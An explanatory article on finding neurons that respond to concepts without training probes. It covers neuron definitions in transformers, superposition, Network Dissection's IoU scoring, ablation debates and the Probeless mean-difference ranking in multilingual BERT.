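# Finding the neurons that respond to a concept without training a probe

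## Neurons, concepts and rankings

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers. Researchers call each entry a neuron and its value on a particular input the neuron's activation. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to, and interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. One of the field's oldest questions is which neurons respond to a named concept, meaning any property a person can use to label inputs, such as being in the past tense, being a place name or being in French.

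A common way to find the neurons that respond to a concept is to train a second, smaller model on the activations and inspect what it has learned. A more direct way is to compute a statistic for every neuron, such as its average activation on French text minus its average on other text, and sort the neurons by that number. The ranking contains thousands or even millions of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect, so anyone relying on it needs some other reason to believe it.

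### What counts as a neuron

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Successive layers revise these vectors. Within a layer, the attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect an earlier "river". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

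$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Inside the MLP block the arithmetic is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a longer one. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. The classic choice for $\sigma$, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length.

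"Neuron" can therefore mean a coordinate of the layer's output, which is one entry of $h_{\text{new}}$, or a hidden unit of the MLP block, which is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$. The base version of *BERT* (2018), a Google language model used in much early work, has 12 layers, each with 768 coordinates and 3,072 hidden units, so it has 9,216 neurons by the first definition and 36,864 by the second. According to the configuration file that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes for Qwen3-8B, the model has 36 layers, each with 4,096 coordinates and 12,288 hidden units, for a total of 442,368 hidden units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only hidden units. The largest of its six models, Mistral-Large, has 88 layers with 28,672 hidden units each, or about 2.5 million in total.

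The word "neuron" has never had a settled meaning. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of any component's output, which covers both readings and also the 64 outputs of a BERT attention head. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition. If someone rotated the residual stream by a fixed amount and adjusted the weights around it to compensate, the network would compute exactly what it did before, but every coordinate would mean something else. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to line up with any one coordinate. Hidden units can't be rotated this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call such units a privileged basis and typically reserve the word "neuron" for them.

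Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports, however, that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained networks. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The axes being ranked are therefore not arbitrary, but there is still less reason to expect one coordinate to match one concept than there is for hidden units.

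Hidden units have a complication of their own. Many recent models use gated units, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe as a product of two readings of the residual stream:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\times(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. With a gate reading of 4, the activation is about 7.9 if the other reading is 2 and about −7.9 if it is −2. Both are strong responses, so a score that counts only high activations will miss a neuron that responds to its concept with large negative ones.

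### From activations to a ranking

Whatever the neuron, the procedure has the same shape. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, give it a compact notation. Start with inputs that carry labels for a concept $C$. Run the network on them and record $z(n,w)$, the activation of neuron $n$ at token $w$. Reduce each neuron's activations to one score, $R(n,C)$, and sort the neurons by it. Methods differ mainly in the choice of $R$, and that choice can change the order even on very little data. Take two made-up neurons and the concept "place name":

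| | Paris | Cairo | table | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two scores can validly rank the same neurons in different orders. Neuron A averages 5 on the place names and 1 on the other words, a gap of 4, while neuron B has a gap of 2, so A ranks first by difference in means. But A's activation is lower on "Cairo" than on "table", while B's is higher on both place names than on either of the other words, so B ranks first by how cleanly it separates the two groups.

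Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that the neurons in a single BERT layer can be ranked in 768! ways, a number with 1,885 digits. They add that finding even the most informative subset of a given size is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact search. Every usable score therefore only approximates the ideal ranking, which is unknown.

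Concepts that belong to a whole passage need one more step, usually averaging each neuron's activation over the passage. This discards information about which words activated the neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that after averaging, a neuron that responds to French nouns looks much like one that responds to French in general.

### Probes, and what remains without them

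A probe is a second model, a classifier that learns to predict the concept from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers then rank neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

A probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on these only by memorising. On ELMo, an early language model, a small neural-network probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Both probes memorised a great deal, but the neural-network probe memorised more, so its score on parts of speech is much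 weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

The weights also depend on how the researcher trained the probe. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and Fan and colleagues describe how the form of the penalty shapes the ranking. Suppose two neurons carry identical signals and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. A penalty on squared weights (L2, or ridge) is 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so it favours sharing. A penalty on absolute weights (L1, or lasso) is 2 either way, so one neuron may end up near the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. A difference in means gives both neurons the same score. It also requires only averaging and sorting, whereas a probe must be trained again for each new concept.

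A direct score normally treats each neuron separately. Sajjad and colleagues list as a limitation that such methods cannot select groups of neurons that represent a concept only in combination. A probe, by contrast, uses all the neurons together.

Doing without a probe also leaves two older problems unsolved. Most direct methods still require someone to label the inputs, so they can find neurons only for concepts that a person thought to label. The results also depend on which inputs someone chooses, however carefully the scores are computed. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If the contrast set contains only the names of people who are not politicians, a neuron for political content in general will score just as well. If it contains random words, a neuron for people's names will too, since few random words have to do with people.

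The same trouble can arise without any labels. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's final layer, number 221. These sentences suggested a clear meaning, but sentences from other datasets suggested different ones, even though the network was unchanged. Wilam (2026) concludes more generally in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a neuron's reading is a distribution over a population of inputs that the researcher chooses. Handwritten templates fix details that nobody has stated, and sampling passages from real text instead leaves those details uncontrolled.

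### Neurons with several meanings

All of this assumes that single neurons are worth ranking, which much of the field has doubted for some years. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found examples in Pythia, a family of open language models, when they looked for neurons that detect any of 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors". On the test data, many individual neurons looked almost perfect: they were active on the whole expression and inactive when either word appeared with a different one. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" nearly perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, because little else activated all three.

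The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as interference, which does little harm as long as two features seldom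 occur together. Storing five features on two axes makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable.

This explanation of polysemantic neurons in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

In practice, researchers responded by studying features instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Barez and colleagues report that many of these features are considerably cleaner than individual neurons, but that many may have no causal role or be illusory. Switching to features also loses some advantages of reading neurons directly, which, as Wilam argues, involves no trained intermediary and identifies parts of the original network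 that a researcher can remove to see what happens. Some researchers still dispute that neurons are unreadable.

### Three claims that a ranking may support

When a ranking puts a neuron at the top for French, a reader may draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the neuron responds to French, that it responds only to French, or that the network uses it to process French.

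The easiest claim to test is that the neuron responds to French, but ranking first is not enough to establish it, because some neuron will rank first even if none responds to French. If all 442,368 hidden units of Qwen3-8B were scored on five French sentences and five others, some would separate the two groups by luck. A neuron whose activations are unrelated to the labels and never tie has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all five French sentences above the others. If every neuron were like this, about 1,750 would be expected to do so. With twenty sentences of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. Using more sentences, and new ones for the final check, guards against lucky results but does not correct a badly chosen contrast between the two groups.

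It is far harder to show that a neuron responds only to French than to show that it responds to French at all. Gurnee and colleagues found a Pythia neuron that looks dedicated to French, but they stress how difficult this would be to prove. One would have to decide what counts as French, since the neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and then rule out rare triggers among billions of tokens.

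Test sets tend to overstate how specifically a neuron responds to a concept. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of tokens in the titles of papers and on 1% of all other tokens. In a test with 100 tokens of each kind, 95 of its 96 firings are on titles. In running text with 10,000 other tokens for every 100 title tokens, it fires 195 times, and fewer than half of those firings are on titles. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron, which detected paper titles with a score above 0.95 out of 1. Fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

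Activations alone cannot show that the network uses the neuron, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish encoded information, which an observer can read from the activations, from used information, which the network relies on for its output. The usual test for use is ablation, which means setting the neuron to zero or another fixed value and measuring what gets worse. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 hidden units, the model's error at predicting the next token rose by 8% on French text and hardly at all on other text. In a model with about 524,000 hidden units, removing one neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2%. Such a small effect is hard to interpret because the network may barely use the neuron, or may use it alongside others that carry the same information and compensate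 when it is removed.

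## Matching image units to labelled regions: Network Dissection

Scoring every neuron in a layer against a long list of concepts, without training a separate classifier, started with image networks. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had reported that a network trained only on scene labels, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen", contained neurons that responded to objects. That finding depended on people looking at the images that activated each neuron most, which is impractical for large networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this manual inspection with a formula.

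The networks are convolutional, so each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. A filter produces one activation for each position, so its output for an image is a coarse grid of numbers. Papers on these networks call a filter and its grid a unit.

### Scoring a unit

The method needs images in which the location of each concept is already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five labelled collections into a dataset called Broden. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to conference slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017). The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

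Bau and colleagues run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position. They then find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. Next they enlarge each coarse grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between neighbouring positions, and mark every place where the enlarged grid reaches the threshold. The marked places form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

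$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as $c$. Each unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. For a layer of 256 units, the method computes about 306,000 scores. Bau and colleagues use them to pick the best concept for each unit, but one could also rank the units for each concept with the same scores.

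Suppose a unit fires in 100 of 20,000 places, which is the top 0.5%. The concept is present in 80 places, and both hold in 40. The union is 100 + 80 − 40 = 140, so the IoU is 40/140, or 0.29. Changing the threshold or the concept changes the score:

| | Unit fires | Concept present | Both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40/140 = 0.29 |
| Threshold lowered to the top 1% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 50/230 = 0.22 |
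| Common concept, unit never fires elsewhere | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 100/2,000 = 0.05 |
| Rare concept, unit never misses it | 100 | 8 | 8 | 8/100 = 0.08 |

Lowering the threshold adds 100 places, but only 10 of them contain the concept, and at least 23 would have had to for the score to rise. The last two rows have similar scores for opposite reasons. One unit fires only on the concept but misses 95% of it, while the other fires on every instance, but 92% of the places where it fires don't contain the concept.

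The fixed threshold also limits the score for common concepts. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of places. A unit that fired only on that colour could score at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055, which is only just above the 0.04 needed to count as a detector. The 0.04 cutoff is still stricter than it looks, because a unit that fired at random in 0.5% of places would be expected to score no more than about 0.005 on any concept.

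### How many detectors there were

Bau and colleagues applied the method to four network designs, AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Some versions had learned to recognise objects from the ImageNet dataset and others to recognise scenes from the Places datasets. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the number of object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two of the designs:

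| Network | Trained on | Units that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Many units share a label, and dog detectors are the most common kind in the ImageNet networks, so Bau and colleagues compare networks by the number of distinct concepts detected. The scene networks score highest in both designs, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. The training task also affected which detectors formed. A network trained to add colour to colourless photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect when the input contains no colour.

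### Human raters and rotated units

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people had already agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those units and 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

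*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, adds that the raters did not know which labels were automatic. It also breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic object labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

Raters saw only the top-activating examples, so a label could pass even if the unit also fired on many other things a little less strongly. The percentages also leave out the 62 units that people had no agreed description for.

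The other check tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had found that the mixtures looked just as meaningful, which would make labelling individual units pointless. Suppose one unit has activation $d$ on dogs and another has activation $c$ on cars. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees replaces these activations with $(d+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d-c)/\sqrt{2}$. Both new units mix dogs with cars, but no information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation.

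Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. But the rotation barely affected accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units, compared with 51.9% with the original ones.

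This is good evidence that the original units line up with concepts more often than arbitrary directions do, but it applies to the layer as a whole and cannot confirm the label of any particular unit. The rotated layer also showed that top-activating examples can be misleading. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture of units looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

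### Labels made of several concepts

Even the best single label on the list can be too narrow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

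They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because the search can keep a short formula unless a longer one scores higher. The formulas are more informative than the rise in the average. The original method labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept in the dataset.

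Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 31% were polysemantic. Some formulas also predicted the network's mistakes. One unit that contributed to the label "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room". This is stronger evidence for a formula than a higher IoU, because the formula correctly predicted how the network would respond to new images.

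Even with longer formulas, the method still depends on its dataset. Mu and Andreas describe a unit that responds to vertical rails, a concept Broden lacks, so the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) loosens this restriction by using a model to mark the regions for whatever concepts the user chooses. Beam search may also miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. With a threshold of 0.5%, the other 99.5% of the unit's behaviour doesn't affect the score.

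### False alarms

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that "detector" is the wrong word for these units. The study recorded AlexNet's activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the unit at all.

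A lower threshold includes more butterflies but also far more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate (the share of butterflies above it) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other images above it). Although this unit had a large gap of 0.82, they found that nearly all the images above the threshold were false alarms. For example, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8% would give the same gap, but would put about 1,100 butterflies above the threshold along with some 57,600 other images.

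They also tested 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The unit with the most buses among its top 100 images had 58, but its IoU was only 0.08. The unit with the highest IoU, 0.17, had 27 buses.

The comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which scores regions within an image, whereas Gale and colleagues scored whole photographs. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so some of the false alarms may have had a bus in the background. A random set of 100 photographs would contain fewer than one bus on average, so 58 indicates a strong response. The units therefore respond to buses, but there is little reason to think they respond only to buses.

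### Whether the network uses the units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised a different objection, that selective units may not matter much to the network. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class, meaning one of the answers the network can give:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

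Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest scores 4/8, or 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage caused by removing it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes,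 not features, so the result does not directly cover a unit that responds to, say, wheels in many classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on Network Dissection, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

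The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some damage, even if only by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after a random rotation, and found that removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a real unit did.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the argument to groups of units in VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%. The top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These were the results on images that had played no part in the ranking:

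| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 barely changed accuracy over all classes, which went from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network relies on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts. But Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on that class, and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that important units can have sensible labels, but not that a high IoU identifies the important units. On that question they report only that units important to many classes tended to have higher IoU scores.

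Ablation can miss units whose loss other units make up for. It also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn selectivity, and learning it sometimes made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. A unit can thus be important to a finished network even though training on the same task with a different penalty would have produced a network that works without it.

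## Ranking by difference in mean activation: Probeless in multilingual BERT

The selectivity score of Morcos and colleagues divides the difference between two average activations by their sum. For language models, Antverg and Belinkov proposed ranking neurons by the difference alone. They named the method Probeless because the two rankings they compared it with both come from trained probes. Most of their experiments use M-BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output. These coordinates can be negative, so the sum of two averages may be close to zero, and dividing by it would make little sense. Unlike IoU, the difference also requires no threshold.

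### Ranking for an attribute or for a label

A grammatical attribute such as tense has several labels, for example past and present. For each label $z$, Antverg and Belinkov average every neuron's activation over all the words that carry the label. If $q_n(z)$ is the average for neuron $n$, the neuron's score is

$$r_n = \sum_{z,z'} |q_n(z) - q_n(z')|$$

The sum is over all pairs of labels. With two labels, the score is the absolute difference between the two averages.

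This gives a ranking for tense as a whole, not for the past tense. Later versions rank neurons for a single label. NeuroX, a software toolkit for analysing neurons, adds up the absolute gaps between the chosen label and each of the others. Fan and colleagues write the score as the average on the concept's words minus the average on all other words, and they keep the sign. Here are the three versions applied to made-up neurons, assuming equal numbers of present and future words:

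| | Past | Present | Future | Score for tense | NeuroX score for past | Signed score for past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Neuron Q | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| Neuron R | 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

All three neurons tie on tense. With three labels, the sum over pairs is twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle average doesn't affect it. The NeuroX score ranks R lower, but it still ranks Q, whose activation falls on the past tense, as high as P, which responds to it, and only the signed score separates the two.

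Whether Q belongs near the top depends on what the ranking is for. Q carries as much information about the past tense as P does, so it should count in a study of where a model stores tense. A strongly negative average can also be a response, as in gated units. But anyone looking for neurons that are active on a concept has to check the sign. A later study used Probeless to look for such neurons for place names.

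Averaging over words in running text also gives common words more weight. Suppose half of the past-tense verbs in a text are "was". A neuron that outputs 4 on "was" and 0 on every other verb averages 2 on the past tense and 0 on the present. A neuron that outputs 2 on every past-tense verb and 0 on every present-tense verb has the same averages, and so the same score. So doing without a probe doesn't remove the problem of memorised words that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed. Antverg and Belinkov dropped any label that applied to fewer than 100 different words, which helps with labels that cover only a handful of words but not with labels dominated by a single very common word.

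### A large gap can be a poor separation

The score also ignores how much a neuron's activation varies among words with the same label. Take two neurons and the two English tenses, where "spread" is the standard deviation within each tense:

| | Average, present | Average, past | Spread | Gap | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Neuron B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

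Probeless ranks B first, although A separates the tenses far better. If the activations are normally distributed, guessing the tense whose average is closer to the neuron's activation is correct more than 99.9% of the time with A and about 55% of the time with B.

The obvious remedy is to divide the difference in means by the neuron's spread. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which looked for neurons that distinguish original literary prose from AI-written prose, does this with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. It also tests each difference for statistical significance, with a cutoff of 0.001 divided by the 98,304 neurons tested, so chance alone should rarely produce a hit. Gurnee and colleagues list the plain mean difference alongside the F-statistic, which compares the variance between groups with the variance within them. Fan and colleagues tried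 dividing by the neuron's range on the concept's words, though one word with an extreme activation can change that range a lot. Wilam also states scores in units of a neuron's spread.

Dividing by the spread isn't always an improvement. A neuron that averages 0.010 on one tense and 0.012 on the other, with a spread of 0.0005, scores 4 and beats B. An observer could use it to identify the tense very reliably, but later layers would need very large weights to do much with a difference of 0.002, so the neuron may have little influence on the model's output. The raw difference, though a poor measure of how cleanly a neuron separates two labels, is a somewhat better guess at how much the neuron could affect later layers.

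How much this matters depends on the model. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that a few unusually large coordinates dominate comparisons between words in XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages, but found no such pattern in M-BERT. A coordinate that averages 50 on both tenses scores zero, but a coordinate of that size needs to change by only 2% between tenses to score higher than neuron A.

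### The same neurons in Spanish and French

Antverg and Belinkov took their words from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels. They used nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and 13 attributes, including tense, number, gender, case and part of speech. Not every attribute was usable in every language, which left 52 pairs of language and attribute. They tested each pair in layers 2, 7 and 12, giving 156 configurations.

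The rankings partly agree across languages, which suggests that they reflect something real. In layer 7, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French have 70 in common, while two random sets of 100 would share about 13. A neuron that responds to one word spelled the same in both languages could hardly explain an overlap this large. Of the three rankings in the study, Probeless was the most consistent across languages.

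The overlaps in XLM-R are harder to interpret. Every pair of configurations, even pairs for different attributes, overlapped at least as much as chance would predict, and usually more. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons in XLM-R encode several attributes at once. However, XLM-R also has a few coordinates with very large values, which would produce the same overlaps if they ranked high for every attribute. The reported data do not distinguish between these explanations.

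### Two rankings that depend on a probe

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) proposed the method that Antverg and Belinkov call Linear. They trained a linear probe to predict the labels, with penalties on both the absolute and the squared weights, and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. They aimed to find individual specialised neurons without discarding groups of neurons that carry similar information.

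Antverg and Belinkov changed one step of the original procedure. They ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight over all the labels, instead of giving each label an equal share of the top places. With equal shares, if one label had ten important neurons and another had two, the first ten places would go to five neurons for each, so three unimportant neurons would rank above five important ones.

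Probe weights also depend on a neuron's scale, but in the opposite direction. If a neuron's activations were ten times larger, its mean difference would also be ten times larger, but its weight in a probe trained without a penalty would be a tenth as large. Linear and Probeless can therefore rank a neuron differently purely because of its scale.

Partly for this reason, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, chose neurons by how well they predict the labels. Their method, which Antverg and Belinkov call Gaussian, fits a multivariate bell curve to the activations for each label, defined by an average for each neuron and a covariance for each pair of neurons. It first picks the neuron that best predicts the labels of new words, then repeatedly adds the one that helps most in combination with those already chosen.

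This would be impractical with most probes, because choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons with a probe that must be retrained for every candidate would take about 38,400 training runs for each attribute. A multivariate bell curve needs only one run, because deleting the entries for some neurons leaves the correct curve for the others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 neurons were enough, on average, to capture most of what the probe could extract about an attribute.

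The procedure never revisits a choice, so it can miss two neurons that predict tense well together but not separately. It also assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of informative neurons whose activations don't. The Gaussian method did not favour this pair, and they found it only by fitting a different distribution.

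### Judging a ranking by the probe that made it

Earlier studies usually checked a ranking by training the same kind of probe again on only the top neurons, and took high accuracy as evidence that the ranking was good. Antverg and Belinkov's first objection, Pitfall I, is that this accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking, so a good probe can make a bad ranking look good and a poor probe can make a good ranking look bad.

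Dalvi and colleagues' regularisation results show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about its ranking of neurons. On English parts of speech, their probe reached 94.01% accuracy without penalties and 93.40% with the penalties they chose. Accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of penalties, even though the penalties directly control which neurons rank highest, so many different rankings are compatible with nearly the same accuracy.

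Antverg and Belinkov separated the two factors by pairing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They used seven rankings: Linear, Gaussian, Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. For each ranking, they trained both probes on the top neurons, up to 150.

In almost half of the 156 configurations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In many of the others, the choice of probe affected accuracy more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the neurons its own method ranked last, than the linear probe was with its best ones. Elsewhere the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even with random or bottom-ranked neurons.

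The Gaussian probe's high accuracy also came partly from memorisation. When the probes used more than a certain number of neurons, the gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks was smaller for the Gaussian probe than for the linear one. The Gaussian probe did especially well on parts of speech, where many words are pronouns, determiners and other members of small fixed sets, which are easy to memorise.

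Holding the probe fixed lets us compare the rankings directly. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons, and even the linear probe did better with it than with its own ranking. The linear ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless usually did worse than both. One likely reason is that its top neurons can be redundant. If the ten neurons with the largest gaps all rise and fall together, they give a probe little more information than one of them would. The Gaussian method adds whichever neuron contributes most to the ones already chosen, so it tends to skip duplicates. Still, each probe generally did better with Probeless's top neurons than with random ones, so the mean difference finds neurons that carry information about the attribute.

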